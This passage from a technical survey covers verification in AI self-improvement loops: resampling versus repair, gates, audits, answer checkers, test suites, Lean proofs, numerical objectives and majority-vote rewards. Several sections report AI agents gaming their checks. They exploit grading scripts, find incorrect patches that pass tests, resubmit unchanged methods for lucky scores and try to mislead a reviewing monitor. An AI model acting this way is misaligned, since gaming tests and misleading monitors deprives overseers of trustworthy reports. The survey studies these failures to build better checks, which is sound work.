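McAndrews's loop had up to four attempts at each problem, while the baseline had one. The loop also ran the same tests that determined the final score. Generating programs from scratch until one passed those tests would have raised the score too, but McAndrews did not try this, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the error reports.

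In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran the missing comparison on similar models, with up to eight retries per problem. The first three rows below show Verma's results on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. The other rows show Arimbur's results on HumanEval, with up to five attempts in total.

| Model | First attempt | Resampling | Repair with error report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
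| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 90.9% | 93.3% |

For the smallest model, repair scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than resampling. Verma attributes the shortfall against resampling to anchoring. Models given their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Replacing the test output with a simple notice of failure made no measurable difference.

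*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found that test output helped on harder cases, which were 290 pairs of a problem and a small model in which none of eight earlier samples had passed. The models solved 8 of these when shown only their failed program, and 26 when also given facts from running it. Resampling also produced 26 solutions, so the facts made up for the harm of showing the failed program but gave no advantage over starting again.

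Plain resampling would therefore probably have matched or beaten McAndrews's 94.0 with the same number of attempts. Either score could count some wrong programs as correct, since Stroebl and colleagues found that HumanEval's original tests pass some incorrect programs. For larger models, repair scores slightly higher in the table, although Arimbur sampled the fresh attempts more randomly than the repairs, and the lead for Llama 3.3 70B is four problems.

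Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, measured the value of feedback separately from that of the verdict. They gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the true verdict on each of its attempts at hard mathematics problems and varied only the accompanying message. Written feedback from an untrained model raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a bare notice that the solution appeared to be wrong. Feedback from a model trained to locate errors added another 3.2 points.

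In the same study, revision beat resampling at equal compute for two of three generators. The third had been trained only to get its first attempt right and had never learned to use feedback. Located feedback is worth the extra work when the error report identifies the fault and the generator can act on it. Otherwise, a bare verdict and a fresh attempt take less work and may work better.

### As a reward in training

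A check on finished candidates can also serve as a reward for training the generator, which may then do better even where no check is available. Wu and Raghunathan demonstrated this with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. They trained it further in a loop where it answered, read feedback and revised. The reward still depended only on whether the final answer matched the known one, and the feedback served only as input text for the generator.

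After this training, the generator's first-attempt accuracy, with no verifier present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest ones. The same amount of further ordinary training brought no gain. The model that wrote the feedback had learned from reference solutions, but most of the gain remained without them. When the generator wrote its own feedback and nothing in the process used those solutions, first-attempt accuracy on the two groups together rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for the full method.

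Training needs verdicts on a very large number of candidates, so the check has to be automatic and fast. An hour-long simulation or an expert's opinion may be practical for one finished design but not for every sample in a training run. A false positive also does more damage in training than in a search, because it makes similar answers more likely on later tasks instead of spoiling only one answer. Using the check as a reward is the better choice when there are many similar tasks, the check is fast and the generator already succeeds some of the time. For a single difficult problem, it is usually simpler to use the check in a search and leave the weights unchanged.

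### As a gate before the record changes

A candidate can succeed at its own task and still damage the record, for example when a patch repairs one function and breaks another. A gate therefore has to compare the record with and without the change, on both old and new cases. Some damage does not show up in tests. Huang and colleagues report that in the Genesis compiler run, an agent accidentally committed a 74,107-line file of compiler output, which its parent agent removed three seconds later.

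Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that wrote both a program for playing an Atari game and the tests for that program. The agents could change either over ten rounds. Without a gate, the final program scored at least 70% on the agent's own tests in all 35 combinations of model and game, but 15 of these programs played worse than a random player.

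The researchers then added a gate that ran the old and new programs on hidden cases and rejected any change that clearly lowered the score. The agent learned only whether the gate had accepted its change. A separate evaluation, which never influenced the loop, measured the results. In a comparison on the game Breakout that gave every method the same number of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden cases. All three methods reached similar peaks, but the ungated agents later fell an average of 6.9 points from their peaks, while the others fell about half a point. Most of the benefit in this small comparison came from keeping the old version after a bad change. The hidden cases had a larger advantage in most of the main Breakout runs, which did not equalise the number of proposals.

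Telling the agents their scores on the hidden cases made the gate less effective for five of six models and no better for the sixth. For one model, the average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs per condition and their results varied widely. An agent can optimise a numerical score, and it can gradually learn from repeated scores what does well on the hidden cases.

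Each decision at a gate requires extra test runs, and a gate will block some real improvements. Small test sets give noisy scores, so deciding how large a difference to require is a statistical question. A gate is worth using when later rounds build on the record and a bad change would be hard to find afterwards, but it does not guarantee progress. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, the gate accepted a program whose score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 on the hidden cases but fell from 17.6 to 13.8 in the separate evaluation.

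### As an outside audit

A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will appear to make progress even if nothing has improved. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate this effect for a loop whose proposals are all exactly as good as the starting system. Each measured score contains independent random error, and the loop accepts a proposal if it beats the current best score. Counting the starting system's score as the first, the i-th score has a 1/i chance of being the highest so far. With 99 proposals, the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2.

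If the random errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain in the reported score is 2.51σ. If σ is two points, luck alone adds about five points. An audit on cases not used in the selection would show an expected gain of zero, because the luck that got a proposal accepted does not carry over to them. In real loops, proposals usually face the same test cases, so their errors are correlated and the false gain can be smaller. The calculation also leaves out that a real generator can learn the peculiarities of those cases, which can make the false gain larger.

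*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents improved a program for processing Quran recitation data. In an early version, the failure report printed the expected answers, so the agents could have memorised them. The researchers removed those answers and set aside part of the data, which they scored themselves after each run. In three runs with Claude, the error on the held-out data was 1.6 to 2 times the error on the data the agent had optimised against.

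An audit loses its independence as soon as its result affects the loop, even if the generator never sees the cases. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) uses three separate measures in an automated research loop. The agent optimises the first, and the second can trigger a reversal of the agent's changes every ten rounds. No component of the loop reads the third, which the researchers evaluate once per run and treat as their main result. An audit can still follow progress over time, as in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), where a separate program waited until the run had ended to score the solution saved from each round. Scripts also searched the starting files for leaked answers.

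Testing on new cases is not enough if the audit's grader has the same bias as the loop's verifier. For example, if a model judge gives long answers higher scores, the loop may train the system to write longer answers. The same judge would then give higher scores on new tasks too, even if the answers were no better. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the grader against an independent reference, such as an executable check or a panel of experts.

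Many published results lack such an audit. Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% reported results on tasks that hadn't been used for any selection. The true share may be lower, since an AI assistant did most of the classifying, and when people classified a random sample, the share was 45%.

An audit cannot guide a run or stop a bad change, so it complements the other checks but does not replace them. If developers respond to a disappointing audit by adjusting the loop until the result improves, they are selecting on the audit's cases themselves, and the next audit needs new ones.

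## Choosing an external check: proofs, tests, answer keys and measurements

A check anywhere in the loop can only be as good as what it compares a candidate with. *External* verifiers use a known answer, the behaviour of a running program, the rules of logic or a measured quantity instead of a model's opinion. Each verifier checks something narrower than whether the candidate is good, and most of its errors come from that difference.

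### Comparison with a known answer

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a key. If the key is correct, a match shows that the final answer is right, but not how the model reached that answer.

Checkers built from fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements from several primary studies. For mathematics, they cite *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which found that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, while the average share of correct answers they accepted was between 86% and 93%. On general science questions, that share fell to between 35% and 58%.

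*TinyV* (Xu et al., 2026) examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct, usually because the answer differed from the key in language, formatting or notation. A checker with a TPR near 90% can produce a share this high. If 85% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker has a TPR of 89% and no false positives, then out of every 100 answers it rejects about 9 correct ones and 15 wrong ones, so 38% of its rejections are mistakes. As the generator improves, correct answers make up a growing share of the rejections.

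Many of these errors come from configuration. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran four configurations of widely used checkers on them. By Gupta and Joshi's account, the share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Xin also found the opposite error in one checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. That might not matter for a physical measurement, but it is wrong for a counting problem.

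Answer keys can also be wrong. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) collected answers that a checker had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of database-query tasks, 62% had annotation errors.

The matching code is easy to write and runs almost instantly. The answer key takes most of the effort, since somebody has to solve every problem first, and the loop can use only problems with known answers. Xu and colleagues reduce wrong rejections by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. This adds 6% to the time of each training step, but they do not report how many wrong answers the small model accepts.

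### Program tests

A program that passes its tests has produced the expected results on the inputs tested. It may still fail on other inputs, so tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass@k fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9% with these tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer set also had errors.

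Those figures describe programs that a model wrote while trying to solve the task. A deliberate search for loopholes finds more. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had an attacker look for patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the attacker succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% when it could revise its attempts. These are percentages of tasks with a loophole, whereas an FPR is the percentage of bad programs that pass. A suite with a low FPR on ordinary programs may still have a loophole that a generator could learn to use, which would harm training much more than a random error would.

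Extra tests written by a model to catch wrong solutions can also reject correct ones. In Rajan's audit, tests that a language model wrote to close the loopholes were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference patch. Running the reference solution against every new test catches this mistake, but only if the reference is correct. Liu and colleagues found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

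A test suite costs more when it has to cover more behaviour. Developers can reduce this cost by repairing the worst suites first. Zhang used 16 sample programs per task to predict where tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. In Rajan's study, an automated repair loop fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

Scripts that grade agents need similar attention, because an agent may be able to reach the files that determine its grade. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 leading models exploited such scripts and found rates from 0% to 22.3%. Hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task success rate.

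### Formal proofs

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or models write both the statement and its proof as code, and a core program called the *kernel* checks them. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement holds in every case it covers, which no finite set of tests can establish.

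The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. This short Lean theorem concludes that a natural number equals 7:

```
theorem seven (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The proof is valid because the assumption `h` requires n to be less than zero, which is impossible for a natural number, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption. Mathematicians call such a statement *vacuous*. Proofs about programs have the same weakness. If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

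Mistakes of this kind are common enough to affect benchmarks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five sets of Lean problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the audit produced 4,833 findings and that the auditors proved 398 of them mechanically. These figures are counts of defects, not an error rate. Vacuous statements and loopholes in the scoring software raised some scores, while unprovable statements lowered others.

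*JURY-RL* (2026) describes a pipeline that automatically translates a model's answer into a formal Lean statement and then tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof, so those errors most likely came from the translation.

Most of the work in a formal check is writing the statement and a proof detailed enough for the kernel to verify. A reviewer then has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, even if the proof is thousands of lines long.

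A proof checker can guide a loop as well as confirm its final result. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2026) used the proof checker Lean to improve an agent's workflow, the program that looks up useful lemmas, asks a model for a proof, calls the checker and retries. An inner loop checked each proof and allowed one repair. In an outer loop, a model read the records of earlier attempts and edited the workflow, and the loop kept the edit only if the new workflow did well on a set of development problems. After 24 hours, the share of 48 held-out problems with an accepted proof had risen from 29.4% to 49.4%, averaged over three runs. On 46 held-out tasks for Verus, a tool for proving that programs meet their specifications, the share rose from 14.8% to 33.4%.

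The agent could not tell from Lean's verdicts why the workflow failed. In one example, proofs failed because a lemma was missing, so the agent raised the number of lemmas it retrieved to 20. The text then exceeded the model's limit. The agent cut the number to 15, lost the lemma it needed, tried 18 and exceeded the limit again. The workflow was failing because the search ranked useful lemmas too low. Jiang and colleagues built a second version that looked for signs of such repetition and tested an explanation before editing the workflow. With the same checker and the same 24 hours, it reached 71.2% on the Lean problems and 59.2% on the Verus tasks.

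### A proof checked after the search: Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by AI agents and checked in Lean, that the speed can do so when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

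The official problem has four versions, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI assigned the two possibilities to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

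The agents reached their proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. That work used GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the internal one that found the proof. The Lean check of the full proof therefore confirmed the result and did not guide the search. OpenAI does not say whether any agents used Lean on intermediate steps earlier.

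OpenAI does describe other guidance. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others. This was a kind of selection between rounds, but OpenAI does not explain how Codex selected the insights or whether anything checked them first.

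According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct. The check applies to the theorem as stated, which covers C and D. It cannot settle the separate question of whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. Scientific American reported that Lean also confirmed an earlier result by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who used Anthropic's models to prove that the Euler equations can blow up.

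### Numerical objectives

A numerical objective gives each candidate a measured score, such as the running time of a program. The loop can use these scores to decide which of two imperfect candidates is better, which it cannot do with a pass-or-fail check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives an example from AlphaEvolve, which is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. A program can check that the small hexagons fit and compute the size of the large one, which is the quantity the mathematician wants to minimize.

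For most goals, developers can measure only a *proxy*, something that tends to go along with the goal. No formula measures a language model's honesty, so benchmarks put the model under pressure and count how often its statements contradict beliefs it has expressed elsewhere. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten alignment failures in small open models by optimising benchmark scores. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request).

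For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other four, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitor checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks.

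The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half of the gap. The agents optimised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they could not succeed by neglecting a benchmark. Closing 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, for example, gives an ordinary average of 26.7% but a geometric mean of zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

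For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also held on Petri for almost every failure. Petri is an automated audit that places a model in simulated adversarial conversations, and it was not used to select any method. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of a more varied objective, the result did not generalise.

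Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do with a fast, repeatable measurement than of who has better ideas.

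Most of the cheating also exploited noise in the scores. A separate monitor examined all 1,601 methods after the runs and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

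An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 an hour for each human researcher. That comparison leaves out the work people had to do to choose, build and validate the benchmarks before the loop could start.

### When no measurement captures the goal: TASTE

Choosing what to research is harder to score than carrying out the research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They had no objective measure of quality, so they used the opinions of experienced researchers as the ground truth.

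Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four people read the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. A limit on how often any proposal could appear brought the total to 92 pairs.

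The opinions needed this much filtering because the researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, one person's preference matched those of others 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, strongly confident preferences matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the final benchmark using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose opinion served as the label. Those scores agreed with the label in 77% of the pairs they could check, even though the person who gave the label had seen a large difference between the proposals in each pair.

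The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so every model except Fable 5 scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 improved with more computation, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so the final scores average both orders. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although they were instructed not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5's accuracy was 69% on the 74 pairs drawn from different questions.

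Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both performed near chance on TASTE, even though they were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents.

The labels also have limits. Researchers had 90 minutes to read and score the 15 proposals for five questions, or six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. A model that disagrees with them may have poor judgment, or it may weigh considerations that a quick reading misses. TASTE provides no way to tell which, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded.

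### The verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
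- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Preparation can make some tasks easier to check. Judging a competition answer from scratch may take as long as solving the problem, but with an answer key it takes a moment. Other tasks are hard to prepare for in this way. For example, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties rarely become popular, so popular benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

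The contrast between the automated researchers and TASTE is better evidence. Both concern AI safety research, but models did well as automated researchers, where benchmarks supplied a score, and badly on TASTE, where the only standard was expert opinion. However, the automated researchers could also test around 150 methods per failure, while models taking TASTE gave judgments without seeing any experimental results, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from measurability alone.

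The Navier–Stokes proof fits the law less well. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but checking this one in Lean took 17 hours and gave only a yes or a no. The law is also about training, and OpenAI does not say how it trained the model that found the proof. Easily checked problems may have given the model its ability, but the published account does not establish this. The automated researchers also depart from Wei's conditions, because each candidate needed half an hour of training before it could be scored. The law also leaves out differences between loops that use the same checker. In Jiang and colleagues' results, two such loops with the same time budget finished 21.8 percentage points apart on the Lean problems.

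The law is most useful for predicting where a loop will be easy to build, but it does not predict whether a higher score will be worth having, because a loop optimises whatever its check measures. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) favours giving AI systems more safety tasks with a numerical score but points out that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving and why. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models, are hard to score.

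### Which check to use

| Check | Use it when | Main error to look for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Each problem has one known, short answer | Correct answers rejected because of their form | Solving every problem in advance |
| Program tests | Running the candidate shows whether it works | Wrong programs accepted because no test covers the fault | Tests that cover enough cases |
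| Proof checker | The claim must hold in every case and has a precise statement | A valid proof of the wrong statement | Writing the statement and proof formally |
| Numerical objective | Candidates differ by degree and a score tracks the goal | Gains from noise or from the proxy alone | Building several measurements and holding some back |
| Expert judgment | No available measurement captures the goal | Experts who disagree with one another | Experts' time for every label |

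## Letting a model check its own work

Many tasks have no answer key, test suite or formal statement. A common substitute is to ask the model to judge its own answers. This needs no labels and works for anything that fits in a prompt. But it brings no outside information into the loop, so it helps only if the model judges answers better than it produces them.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

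Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, describe several reasons why a model can be better at checking answers than at producing them. Some problems are much quicker to check than to solve, such as the number game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Facts are easier to recognise than to recall, because the model only has to choose between "true" and "false" instead of writing out a name. Models can also prefer writing that is better than their own, though nobody can measure writing quality objectively.

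A check that is easy for a program can still be hard for a model. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its attempts by its own verdicts added 17.0 percentage points. Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing from this filtering. Checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box, but these smaller models could not do that reliably.

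On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering answers by the model's own checks changed the accuracy of every Qwen-2 model by less than one percentage point, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so asking it to check its answer adds little.

The experiments by Davidson and colleagues seem to contradict this. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they learned to state it. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged recall much more than recognition.

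The two results are compatible because the candidate answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the correct answer for the model to judge, whereas Song and colleagues had each model choose among its own answers. A model that can recognise a correct answer but never generates it does well on the first test and gains nothing on the second. Recognition therefore helps a loop most when a search engine, another model or some other source proposes the candidates.

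A model can also accept outdated answers when it checks facts. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A loop that relied on such a model to check facts would let outdated answers through.

### The gap in models of different sizes

In December 2024, Song and colleagues published measurements for base models (models without later instruction training) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They sampled 128 responses to each problem in GSM8K and MATH and had the same model judge each response. Depending on the method, the verdict was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct", a judgment it made after writing out its reasoning, or the result of a tournament between pairs of responses. They then calculated the generation–verification gap, which is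 the gain from filtering the responses by these verdicts.

In the weakest models, including Llama-2 7B and the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, the gap was zero or negative for nearly every method. These models solved some problems, but their checks did not pick out the correct answers. When models checked answers using written reasoning and a score out of ten, the *relative* gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement, rose steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not. The two measures can differ because a model that goes from 40% to 46% accuracy removes a tenth of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 93% gains fewer points but removes 30% of its errors.

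Song and colleagues also had one model judge another's work. The gap grew with larger verifiers and shrank with larger generators, because stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to notice. Both effects apply when a model that checks itself improves. The models also rated their own work generously, and each gave ten out of ten more often than any other score.

Different ways of asking for a verdict often disagreed, so combining them can help. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods each gained 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the responses that passed all three gained 3.7. These models are much weaker than current ones, so self-checking probably starts to work at smaller sizes today.

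### Saturation and loss of diversity

The gains did not last when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the responses the models had accepted. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. It fell that far in one round when the verdict was just the probability of "Correct".

Coverage, the chance that at least one of a model's samples is right, rose for small numbers of samples but fell for large ones. To see how both can happen, suppose a model answers one question correctly half of the time and another 5% of the time, and its own check wrongly rejects the rare right answers to the second. After training, it always gets the first right and never the second. Its average accuracy rises from 27.5% to 50%, while its coverage with 50 samples falls from about 96% to 50%. Song and colleagues suspect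 that this inability to verify rare right answers caused the decline they measured.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a simple mathematical account of the slowdown. They measure ability by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to its own response, so a lower value counts as better. Let U_s be the uncertainty of the model's ordinary responses, U_v that of the responses it selects after checking, and G the difference between them. The account assumes that the gap drives both kinds of improvement:

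dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b), with α > β.

The model's ordinary responses improve faster than its selected ones, so the gap closes exponentially towards a limit G_∞ = b/k. The final uncertainty of the ordinary responses is

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α/(α − β) × (G(0) − G_∞).

For example, suppose that U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.7, and that U_s falls twice as fast. If the gap closes completely, both end at 0.4. If the selected responses had not improved during training, U_s would have stopped at 0.7. A loop can therefore gain more than its initial gap, but that gap still limits the total gain. In an extended version of the theory, adding a small amount of outside data to the verification step has about the same final effect whether it is added early or late.

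Sun and colleagues report that measured uncertainty follows these curves in several models. The equations describe the pattern but don't explain it, because they assume the link between the gap and the speed of learning. More importantly, a model can become more certain of a wrong answer, which would appear as progress on this measure.

### Majority votes as a reward

A developer can sample many responses from a model and treat the most common final answer as correct, instead of asking the model for a verdict. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for training. The model wrote 64 responses to each question, and the most common answer became the label. During reinforcement learning, responses that matched the label received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The questions came from the benchmarks used for evaluation, but training did not use the true answers.

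At the start of training on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The reason is that a wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to any wrong response that doesn't match it. Suppose 100 responses to one problem divide as follows:

| Final answer | Responses | Reward given | Correct reward |
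|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, which is wrong | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| The right answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers | 87 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the label is wrong, but 87% of the rewards are right. If the same share is right on every problem with a wrong label, and all rewards are right on the 37% of problems with correct labels, then the share of correct rewards overall is 0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 87%, or about 92%. The example requires the model's mistakes to be widely scattered, and they were, since its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses on average.

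A reward accuracy of 92% overstates how good the training signal is. In the example, all 12 responses that receive a reward of 1 give the same wrong answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization gives each of them a score of about +2.71 and the only correct response −0.37, so training on this problem reinforces the wrong answer. Improvement has to come from problems where the majority is right, and from whatever the model learns on them that helps with other problems.

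The improvement was nevertheless large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA's science questions fell by 1.4 points. Gupta and Joshi warn that this model's pretraining data may have included some of the mathematics problems. That cannot easily explain every gain, since Llama 3.1 8B, from a different model family, also improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

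Training did more than make the model repeat its original majority answers. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right. Part of the gain may also come from finishing answers within the length limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the same model's answers averaged 2,339 tokens (pieces of words) before training, with a limit of 3,072, and 624 after. Gains were smallest on the hardest problems, at 16.8 points, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

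### Why longer training collapses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same majority-vote reward to a much larger set of about 17,000 problems. At first, Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved as fast as it did with true answers. Later, its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Changing the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct rewards in one run fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

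This happens because voting rewards agreement. He et al. show that an idealised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. Filtering follows the same kind of rule, except that with voting the multiplier applies to the most common answer, whether or not it is good. With β = 1, an answer that starts with 40% of the responses would reach 64%, 83% and 93% in three updates. If that answer is wrong, the rewards become less accurate as its share grows. In the earlier example, a wrong answer that grew from 12 to 60 of the 100 responses would reduce the share of correct rewards from 87% to 39%.

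He et al. prove that training converges to the initial majority answer if the majority never changes. They also tested training on one problem at a time, with rewards based on low uncertainty instead of votes. In 22 of 25 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong.

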